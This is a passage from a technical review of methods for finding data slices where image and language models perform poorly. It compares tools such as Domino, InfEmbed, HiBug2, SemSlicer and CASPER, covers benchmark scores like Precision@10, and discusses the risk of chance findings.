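so the weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. Spotlight moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss, on condition that the weights add up to at least S. Without that condition it could shrink onto the single worst image. For images d'Eon and colleagues set S at 2% of the data, or 1,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Smaller regions were too selective to show any pattern, and larger ones took in too much. To find another region, the program reduces the loss of the images it has already lit up and searches again.

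The researchers tried this on a model that predicts perceived gender from faces. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The model had no access to labels for age or race, and no labels existed for shadows or profiles. On ImageNet, the regions contained images from multiple classes, with one full of tools and another full of dogs. GEORGE, an earlier method, clusters each class separately, so it could not have found such groups. However, this evidence is based on the researchers' own interpretation of the images, and they call their results on chest X-rays more ambiguous.

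Domino divides up all the data, while Spotlight searches for one bad region at a time. Domino also separates kinds of error, whereas Spotlight measures error only by the loss, which can be equally high for a missed patient and a false alarm.

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, is based on the idea that clustering is easier with fewer numbers per image. For the images of one class, it compresses each image's output from the model's last hidden layer to two numbers, which gives a flat map. It then adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number and clusters the images. It ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and ranks above a group of eight images that are all misclassified, which scores 8. A person can also draw group boundaries on the map by hand.

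### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

Two images can look alike and fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define coherence differently, as errors that are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is the change in the loss on z if the model had trained without z′. Retraining the model once for every training example would take far too long, so they use an estimate:

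I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on an example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Influence is large when the gradients of the two examples point in the same or opposite directions.

A test image has one such value for every training example, which is too many to cluster. InfEmbed compresses them to about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a training image's numbers and a test image's numbers recovers the influence. It then clusters the test images by these numbers using K-means, a standard algorithm.

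A simplified case, in which only the model's last layer counts, shows what this brings together. The similarity of two images is then

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the last-layer embedding, y the true label written as zeros and ones, and p the model's probabilities. Take two ill patients to whom the model gives a 10% chance of being ill. Both have y − p = (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. For a missed patient and an equally confident false alarm it is −1.62, which pushes them apart. If the model is almost certain and right about one of the patients, the factor is close to 0. InfEmbed thus separates kinds of error without a weight like Domino's γ.

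The method can also point to a cause by listing each weak slice's "opponents", the training images that did most to raise the loss on that slice. Wang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with a model that was 69% accurate, looking for slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy. They found 25 slices containing 954 images in total, on which the model was 34.9% accurate. One slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. All the opponents the researchers inspected for it contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. Few people would have proposed that slice or been able to name it from the test images alone.

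In another experiment, they deliberately created a weak slice by adding a mark to every training X-ray from one age group and leaving the test X-rays unmarked. The weakest slice found consisted of that age group, and around 80% of its opponents were marked X-rays. An evaluator still has to look at the opponents to work out which feature caused the errors.

### Starting from words

All the methods so far form groups first and look for words afterwards. If the embedding mixes several properties together, the groups will too, and no caption will fit. Chen and colleagues reverse the order. Their program, HiBug2, has a GPT model write the columns that the images lack:

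1. The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, such as the object's shape, the clutter behind it and the sharpness. It gets some of them by comparing pairs of images from the dataset, and others by listing what might make the task hard.
2. It fixes a set of possible values, called tags, for each attribute, and then tags every image.
3. A search program tries combinations of tags and skips any with fewer than ten images.

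The third step uses the table search again, with the same pruning by minimum support. For combinations of four attributes, this search ran about 510 times as fast as counting every combination separately. Each slice is a list of tags, which also serves as its description.

The program returns many slices. Chen and colleagues searched combinations of three attributes and counted a slice as weak if the model scored at least 0.2 lower on it than overall. On pictures of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086 weak slices for ResNet-18 and 499 for CLIP. For the smallest of four models that locate people's limbs, they found 11,357. Many of these slices must overlap, and some probably look weak only by chance. If a model's true accuracy on a slice is 80%, it will get five or more of ten images drawn from that slice wrong about once in 30 tries, and the search tries thousands of combinations.

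Agreement between models is better evidence that some of the slices are real. Among four models that detect cars and pedestrians, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average, which suggests that those scenes are hard for any such model. The overlap was only 31% for the three bear classifiers. HiBug2 also proposes slices that the test data don't contain, either by swapping a tag for a similar one or by asking GPT. Bear classification accuracy was 7.6% lower than overall on the slices proposed by swapping tags and 18.4% lower on those proposed by GPT. Adding training images selected using weak slices improved three models.

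Tags describe relations poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not identify what is hiding the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, replace tags with behavioural hypotheses, which are testable written statements about where or why a model fails, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They study models that find and outline objects. Such a model may find ten cars in a photograph and miss one, so a label for the whole image is too coarse. GH-ESD therefore judges each object or mistaken region separately.

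A language model writes some hypotheses from general knowledge of the task and others from descriptions of a sample of the images. A second model, which accepts images and text, then answers whether each object fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD uses the scores that this model gives to "yes" and "no" before it answers, z_yes and z_no, to compute a degree of match between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

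Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give a match of 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. GH-ESD keeps objects with c above 0.5, sorts them, slides a window along the list and measures the slope of error against c in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Taking the steepest of many windows makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It accepted the right hypotheses about equally well, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the steepest-window test. The stricter test rejected the plausible-sounding hypothesis "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently as images matched that description more closely.

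### CB-SLICE and mistaken concepts

Captions and hypotheses come from models separate from the one under test, so they may describe a group correctly but be wrong about why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts from the image, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. An evaluator can overwrite a concept and see how the predicted class changes.

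CB-SLICE takes only the test images that the model got wrong and proceeds in three steps.

**Select the concepts that matter.** For each image and each concept i, it computes how much the answer would be expected to change if someone fixed that concept:

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ_absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ_present ‖ ŷ)

ĉ_i is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the original answer, and ŷ_absent and ŷ_present are the answers after setting the concept to 0 or 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Say the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.8. If removing the concept lowers "waterbird" to 0.3 and confirming it raises "waterbird" to 0.9, the divergences are 0.58 and 0.04, and T is 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.15. A concept that the second stage ignores scores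 0. CB-SLICE averages the scores within each true class and keeps the highest.

To group the errors, the method clusters the images by the model's predictions for the selected concepts. Two extra terms in the objective push images into the same group if they share both true and predicted concepts, so that each group captures one pattern of mistakes.

To explain each group, the method changes each concept again and measures how much this affects the image's membership in the group. It uses the concepts with the largest effect as the group's keywords, and marks each one as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted.

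One group in the researchers' bird data contained landbirds that the model called waterbirds. The model had also wrongly predicted the keyword "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the birds with that label are waterbirds. The water in the images' backgrounds was not enough to explain the errors, because the model was right on about 80% of landbirds over water. In other groups, the model predicted every keyword correctly but still gave the wrong class, usually because that combination of keywords was rare in training.

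CB-SLICE requires a full set of concept annotations. The bird data had 112 labels for parts of the bird, plus the background. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method also requires training a concept bottleneck model and may do worse when annotations are noisy or incomplete. A more basic difficulty with using it on unlabelled images is that the concept list in each of their four test datasets included the properties that define the known weak slices. An evaluator who has those labels could put them in a table and run SliceLine. In that situation, CB-SLICE adds an account of which concepts the model got wrong.

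### Known slices and Precision@10

To score a method, researchers need to know what it should have found. Eyuboglu and colleagues took datasets that do have extra labels, hid those labels from the methods and produced weak slices on purpose. They did so in three ways:

- For a rare slice, they cut one subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class in the training data.
- For a correlation slice, they selected training images so that the class went together with some other property, as collapsed lungs do with drains.
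- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

The researchers then trained a model on each altered dataset and kept the case if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the slice than outside it. This gave 1,235 cases, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain recordings.

The usual score is Precision@10. For each known slice, the evaluator takes the ten images that each returned group ranks highest, counts how many belong to the slice, and keeps the best group's count. The score is the average over the T known slices:

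Precision@10 = (1/T) · Σ_i max_j (top-ten images of group j that belong to slice i) / 10

Take Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The known weak slices are the birds in the wrong place. Suppose a method returns three groups with these counts:

| Known slice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 8 | 3 | 1 |
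| Landbirds on water | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The best counts are 8 and 5, so Precision@10 is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. The third group doesn't affect the score, and adding 20 more useless groups wouldn't either. The score also excludes images ranked below the top ten, even if the slice has 500 members. Because only the best group counts, 25 groups drawn at random will score about 0.2 on average for a slice that makes up 5% of the images.

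Domino found the known slice in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Domino's advantage was largest on rare and noisy-label slices. On correlation slices in photographs, it did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts the images by true label and prediction and returns each combination as a group. That makes sense, because if a model relies on drains, the collapsed lungs it misses are mostly the ones without drains. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, so an evaluator may not need a slice discovery method for the situation tested in more than half of this benchmark.

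Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on the same settings and report higher Precision@10 than Domino's in eight of nine categories:

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
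| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

### From drawn squares to photographs

Most of these settings plant one weakness in a model, but a real model may have many. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a set of simple drawings in which a model has to detect whether a square is present. They planted one to three weak slices in each model by mislabelling the training images in those slices. They then checked that the model was about 99% accurate outside the slices and almost always wrong inside them, which confirmed that they had a complete list of its weaknesses.

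With a complete list of the weak slices, they could count the slices a method missed and its false finds. A group of images belongs to a slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. A method has found a slice if the groups belonging to it together cover at least 80% of the slice. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, with both thresholds lowered to 50%. Barlow, the fourth method in their comparison, sorts images with a decision tree.

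| Method | Slices found, drawings | Groups matching no slice, drawings | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did far worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because CLIP learned from photographs and suits them better than drawings. When a model had more slices, all the methods found a smaller share of them, often because they merged two slices into one group. On the photographs, they were worse at finding narrow slices such as "elephants with people" than broad ones such as "zebras". When Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test on drawings, InfEmbed found 91% of the slices and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups matched no slice, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

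### The 2025 and 2026 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark for object detection, from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 weak slices, 21 for detecting objects and 21 for outlining them. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. The researchers adapted FACTS, a clustering method, and HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, to the task. The methods scored as follows on the detection slices.

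| Images counted | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 with GPT | HiBug2 with Gemini | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD barely beats HiBug2 in the top five, but its lead grows further down the list. It also returned 102 slices where HiBug2 returned 3,666, so there are far fewer to read. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each slice was relevant to a known one, and counted 74% of GH-ESD's slices as relevant, against 36% of HiBug2's. The same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so the results may be biased towards its wording. Most of the benefit came from general knowledge. Hypotheses written from the task description alone scored 0.62, those drawn from the data alone scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73.

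Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five methods on four datasets with known slices. These are the Precision@10 scores for concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained one after the other:

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
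| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE leads on three datasets and ties with GEORGE on the fourth. Its concept labels give it an advantage, and so does sorting only the errors, since several of the other methods also sort images that the model got right. The paper also shows that a top-ten score can be a poor guide to the rest of a group. On Waterbirds, Domino scores 0.72 and CB-SLICE 0.78, but only 17% of all the images in Domino's matching groups came from the known slices, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

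Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues also tested Domino on Waterbirds and report a perfect 1.00, the same as GH-ESD, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72 depending on the model. One likely reason is the choice of test images. Konforti and colleagues took theirs from the training data, where birds in the wrong place are rare, because the official validation set lacks that imbalance and would reveal the answer. Spotlight's results vary even more, from second place on drawings to scores near zero on Waterbirds. A single published score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, unless the benchmark's images and model are similar to the evaluator's own.

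### No complete list for real images

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the true slices. Plumb and colleagues point out that making one would mean checking every describable subset of the data. Without such a list, an evaluator cannot tell what share of a model's weaknesses a method has found, or whether a group that matches no known slice is a false positive or a real weakness. Even planting slices in photographs is unreliable. On COCO, the models learned all the intended weaknesses in only 65 of 90 attempts, and they probably had others that nobody planted.

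Benchmark builders have dealt with this by removing the unknown errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted slice fall at random. In GESD, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices. Both steps make the scores easier to interpret, but they also make the task easier than a real audit, where the model makes unrelated mistakes outside the weak slice.

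The missing list also makes the methods harder to tune. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 practice models whose weaknesses they knew, and found that some settings made a large difference. An evaluator with a new model has no such practice set. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give practitioners a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on slices that the tool did not find.

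Plumb and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't need a list of known weaknesses. A person looks at a group of images returned by the method and writes down a hypothesis, such as "the model does badly on zebras outdoors". The evaluator then collects new pictures of zebras outdoors and measures the model's accuracy on them. This tests each hypothesis separately, but cannot show how many weaknesses the method missed.

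## How are slices found in text and in the results of language models?

An evaluator who suspects that a model fails on some kind of text can test this by finding all the text of that kind in the existing data. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer whose toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments, has wrongly flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. To learn whether this happens regularly, the developer needs all the comments related to Muslims, but no column in the data identifies them.

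A keyword search finds only some of the texts in a slice. A search for "Muslim" and "Islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. Yang and colleagues then read 30% of those reviews and added phrases such as "far from" and "neighborhood", but the search still found only 65%.

Practitioners tend to slice text by properties that are easy to compute. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and counted 282 uses of 17 slicing properties. All but three uses relied on existing records, such as the language of a text, or on something a short program can compute, such as its length. But developers often suspect problems that depend on meaning. In an earlier set of 41 tests for language programs, 32 would be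 hard to turn into a keyword search, such as a test of whether a model gives the author's opinion more weight than other people's.

Scoring is the other difficulty. A toxicity classifier's yes-or-no output can be marked right or wrong, but an article has many good summaries and a chatbot's reply can be partly right. Without a clear mark for each instance, accuracy can't be compared between slices. Most of the methods below avoid this problem by using tasks with checkable answers, and one replaces accuracy with a different measure.

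### A question put to every text

Yang and colleagues' program, SemSlicer, has a language model fill in the missing column:

1. The user names a property, such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a question: "Is the text related to Muslim?" The user or a language model can improve the wording.
2. The program clusters the texts by their embeddings and takes one from each of eight clusters, to get a varied sample. A strong model, GPT-4 in the tests, answers the question for these eight.
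3. A smaller, cheaper model receives the question and the eight worked examples, and answers yes or no for every text in the dataset. The texts with a "yes" form the slice.

The researchers tested this on 26 slices whose members were already known and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong to the slice) with recall (the share of the slice that the program found). The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which one of the researchers described the property and edited the question averaged 75.9%. Automatically labelling 6,000 comments for one property cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

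They then checked whether labels of this quality lead to the right conclusions about a model. With the known labels, they found that 7 of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their whole dataset. With the automatic labels, they found all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

SemSlicer can only test properties that somebody names, and people do not always name the one they mean. One researcher used it to study how closely language models' judgments agreed with those of different groups of people. The "gender" slice was full of texts that merely contained gendered pronouns, but the researcher was interested in unequal power between men and women. Producing three new slices based on "power imbalance" took seven minutes. On texts about age-related power imbalance, the model agreed much less with annotators over 40, which the overall results had not revealed.

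### When one model labels the data used to judge another

SemSlicer's F1 for individual slices can be far from its average. The automatic version scored 95% for comments about Muslims in one dataset and 30% for comments about men in another. Rare properties are especially hard to label accurately. Suppose 30 of 6,000 comments have some property, and a labelling model finds all 30 but also wrongly labels 1% of the rest as having it. That adds about 60 comments, so two-thirds of the slice does not belong, and F1 is 50%.

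Wrongly included texts usually make a weakness look smaller. Let p be the share of the labelled slice that really belongs, a_in the model's accuracy on the true slice and a_out its accuracy on the data outside it. If the wrongly included texts are typical of the outside data, and the correctly included ones are typical of the slice, then

measured accuracy = p · a_in + (1 − p) · a_out

measured gap = a_out − measured accuracy = p · (a_out − a_in)

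With a true gap of 20 points and a p of 0.5, the evaluator will measure a gap of only 10 points.

The results on CivilComments, a set of online comments, are consistent with this. The toxicity classifier was 93.5% accurate overall. For seven of the eight groups tested, it looked more accurate on SemSlicer's slice than on the slice labelled by people. On comments about gay people, for example, its accuracy was 82.8% by the human labels and 87.8% by SemSlicer's. Both sets of labels correctly showed that the classifier was weaker on this slice, but SemSlicer's put it only 5.7 points below the overall accuracy, compared with 10.7 by the human labels.

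Labelling errors can also make a model seem weak on a slice where it isn't. The one false alarm was the slice "gay" in HateCheck, a set of test comments for hate-speech detectors. The detector was right on 70.6% of the true slice, slightly above its overall 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of SemSlicer's version. The labelling model may have wrongly included comments about trans people, on which the detector was right only 53.3% of the time. If it had included all of those along with all the comments about gay people, F1 would have been 70% and measured accuracy 63%, close to the 70% and 64% that Yang and colleagues report. A developer relying on this slice would have tried to improve the detector on comments about gay people, when its serious weakness was on comments about trans people.

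Texts missing from a slice can also distort the evaluation. A labelling model may miss comments that refer to a group only indirectly, and the classifier may get these same comments wrong. The slice would then lack its hardest examples. This is more likely when the two models were trained on similar text, because they may make the same mistakes.

Human labels can also be wrong. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the human labels had excluded, and judged that 24 belonged, such as comments about Christians that mentioned only "scripture" or "church". However, they made that judgment themselves and looked only at comments the program had added. A fairer check would have outsiders read a random sample of both accepted and rejected texts without seeing either set of labels. The results also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers had a language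 model write the question from scratch five times, F1 for a single slice varied by up to 14 points.

### Asking a person about a few cases

If human labels are better but expensive, a program can try to choose the few that will help most. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a mistake by GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London. Perhaps the model treats cold places as northern. A program might then select a similar case, such as GPT-5 saying that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and a person would judge whether it shows the same pattern. That judgement becomes a new training label for a small classifier that recognises members of the slice, and the program selects the next case to label.

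The program can choose the case on which the small classifier is least confident, a case unlike those already labelled, or a random case for the annotator to label next. The researchers compared these strategies on online comments, representing each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model. They used the dataset's existing labels in place of an annotator. Choosing the cases on which the classifier was least confident worked best.

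The main test used comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree":

| Comments represented by | Small classifier | Labels used | Share of available labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | Neural network | 250 | 2% | 85.8% |
| Raw activity | Linear classifier | 3,500 | 28% | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 1,460 | 12% | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | Linear classifier | 1,000 | 8% | 83.0% |

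The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a long list of numbers using a few active features from a large set. Zhang and colleagues report needing 2% to 10% of the labels, but two of these four set-ups needed more. The set-up that needed the fewest labels also required careful tuning, which is difficult when few labels are available.

The number of labels needed also depended on the kind of slice. A few hundred were enough to recognise comments about women or comments about Christians, since the comments in each slice share vocabulary. Comments that readers found sad have less in common, and the classifier barely improved at recognising them with fewer than 1,000 labels. These accuracies need to be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of comments lie outside a slice, a program that always answers "no" is 80% accurate. They also measure only how well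 the classifier recognises members of a slice, not whether a language model does badly on them.

### Text with no right answer

For open-ended text, *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) replaces accuracy with probability. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so an evaluator can take an existing document and see what probability the model gave each word that came next. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, an average over the whole text that is lower when the model predicts better. Like aggregate accuracy, perplexity does not show where two models differ.

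BehaviorBox looks for the differences word by word:

1. It represents each word in its context by an embedding of 768 numbers, and adds the probabilities that the two models gave the word.
2. It trains a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists, of which about 50 are active per word. The two probabilities get extra weight, as errors do in Domino.
3. For each feature, it collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the models' probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. The second condition catches rare words, such as one with a probability of 0.003 under one model and 0.001 under the other.
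4. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes what the words have in common, then checks its description against the examples.

Tjuatja and Neubig ran this method on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Perplexity poorly predicted how many differences they found between models. The chat version of Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity than the base version, 13.9 against 9.9, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features on which they differed, including several in storytelling and conversation. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but they differed on more features than any other pair compared. The larger models in each family were better at archaic spelling and dialect.

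Because predicting existing text differs from writing, the researchers also had the two 13-billion-parameter models write freely. They chose eight strings from the features, four expected to be more frequent in each model's writing, and compared how often they appeared in 500 texts from each model. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant in the expected direction. The "morrow" of the old spelling "to-morrow" never appeared in those texts, but in 5,000 others Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did. The features therefore predict something about what the models write, but many concern tabs, commas and quotation marks, which may matter little to someone choosing between the models.

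The language model's descriptions can also mislead. Some were slightly wrong, and Tjuatja and Neubig rewrote them by hand. They discarded a feature if its words had nothing in common or if its description fitted fewer than ten of the words. Since a feature could have up to 50 words, a description could pass the second test while fitting only a fifth of them.

### Benchmark questions grouped by skill

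Most published results for language models come from benchmarks with fixed answers. These are easy to score, but their names give little information about the skills each question needs. *EvalTree* (2025) groups the questions by skill. A language model writes a short description of the ability each question tests. The program then embeds the descriptions and clusters them repeatedly, dividing the full set of questions into smaller and smaller groups. A language model names each group based on the groups inside it. The result is a tree with the evaluated model's accuracy at every fork. A branch for geometry, for example, might divide into areas and angles. An evaluator can see the model's strengths and weaknesses at any level of detail, although the smallest groups contain few questions.

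In a tree, each question has only one place, even if it needs several skills. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) instead records four attributes for every question: the information provided, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. This turns a benchmark into a table, and a slice can combine any of the attributes. The paper applies the scheme to sixteen benchmarks.

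The fourth attribute explained a drop in one model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After a further round of training on general text, the score fell by 47%, to 25.1. The form of the model's answers showed that it often gave the right one and then kept writing, which made it look worse at reasoning. A setting in the training program had stopped it from learning the marker that ends an answer. Correcting that setting, with the same training data, raised the score to 66.4, well above its level before the extra training.

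In a second case, the model did lack a skill. It could solve almost none of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 128 attempts at each. Sorting the problems by operation showed that it failed on particular combinations, such as counting while keeping track of constraints. Li and colleagues chose extra training examples with those combinations. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts then rose from 6.7% to 26.7% (eight of 30) on the 2025 competition and from zero to the same share on the 2026 one. The model was still far from solving them reliably, but in both cases the slices led to a repair that worked.

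Asking a model what it is bad at is no substitute for testing it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 33 models that accept images. Each model saw examples of a kind of question and predicted how many of 100 similar ones it would get right. The predictions identified which of two visual skills was harder for the model in 52% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other examples raised this to between 58% and 68%. The average results of the other models identified the harder skill in 94% of pairs, so much of what is hard for one model is hard for the others too.

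### Easy questions and consistent answers

Vision was also the main weakness in a recent test of simple tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models. They sorted 500 pilot questions into 23 narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. Every question had to be easy to explain, easy for ordinary people and embarrassing if a model got it wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The final test has 544 questions in 20 categories, arranged in groups of four close variants.

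The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These consistency scores fall quickly even when errors are few. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A business that runs a task thousands of times without supervision needs to know about this drop, which a single-try average does not make obvious.

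On the test, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols, which suggests that the errors often begin with misreading the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 image questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses, in tasks ranging from reading text to following objects. It cautions that these failures alone do not show what causes them.

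The 73% is a share of the errors, so the error rate on visual questions also depends on how many of the questions are visual. Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already failed, the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday simple tasks. They are better evidence of which simple tasks models still do unreliably and how much models differ in consistency. The gap between a model's score for solving a group of variants at least once in four tries and its score for solving the group consistently was 7.6 points for the most consistent model and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

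In an earlier approach, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing benchmarks and looked for the most difficult one on which a model scores 100%. Six of the revised benchmarks covered mathematics, from single additions to high-school problems. The answer key must be faultless, because one wrong entry would keep a perfect model from scoring 100%.

### What to retest after a change

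Companies often replace the model behind a product or reword the prompt that instructs it. Developers of ordinary software rerun their old tests after each change and treat any new failure as a bug. With a language model, a single new failure may mean little, because a better version can still fail some cases that the old one got right. The overall score can also mislead, because it can rise while one kind of task gets worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests by slices.

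They studied an agent that repairs software, a language model that can run commands and edit files, on 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four changes gave these results:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 52 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 52 | 7 |
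| New rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 52 | 28 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 60 | 12 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score, but each of them worsened results on at least seven slices. Even the new command format, which increased the total number of problems solved by 123, worsened results on a fifth of the slices.

Some of these declines are probably noise. The slices average eight to ten problems, and Muse and colleagues counted even one more failure as a decline. They also built the slices so that the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed on all the problems in each. If the old version solved every problem in a slice, a new version can only match it or do worse, so even a harmless change would seem to lower performance on some slices.

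CASPER is designed to find the damaged slices without rerunning every problem. It first runs the old version on all the problems and takes ten measurements from the log of each attempt, such as how much of the work was testing and how often the agent returned to the same file. A search program then groups problems with similar measurements and similar outcomes. After a change, CASPER runs the new version on only a few problems from each slice. Two from each of 52 slices would take 104 runs instead of 500. It uses the new failures and the changes in the agent's behaviour to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, and developers test the top-ranked slices in full.

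This ranking beat a random order for all four changes and at every testing budget that Muse and colleagues tried. Random order is a weak baseline, but they found no existing method to compare with. The groups reflect how the agent worked rather than what the problems were about, so they may be more useful for deciding what to rerun than for telling a customer which tasks to avoid.

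## How can a real weak slice be told from a chance one?

A search through thousands of slices will find some with low accuracy by chance, even if the model is equally good on all of them. An evaluator who reports the worst slice therefore needs evidence that its low accuracy is not due to chance, and an estimate of the accuracy gap that isn't inflated by chance.

### Why the worst of many slices looks worse than it is

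Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every kind of input, and an evaluator measures it on 20 separate slices of 50 instances each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 accuracies will average about 69%. If the evaluator then tests the model on new instances from that slice, accuracy will return to about 80%. With 500 instances per slice, the lowest accuracy would average about 77%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The most extreme of several measurements tends to be extreme partly by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same problem in randomized experiments, found in simulations that the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and options that were nearly equal.

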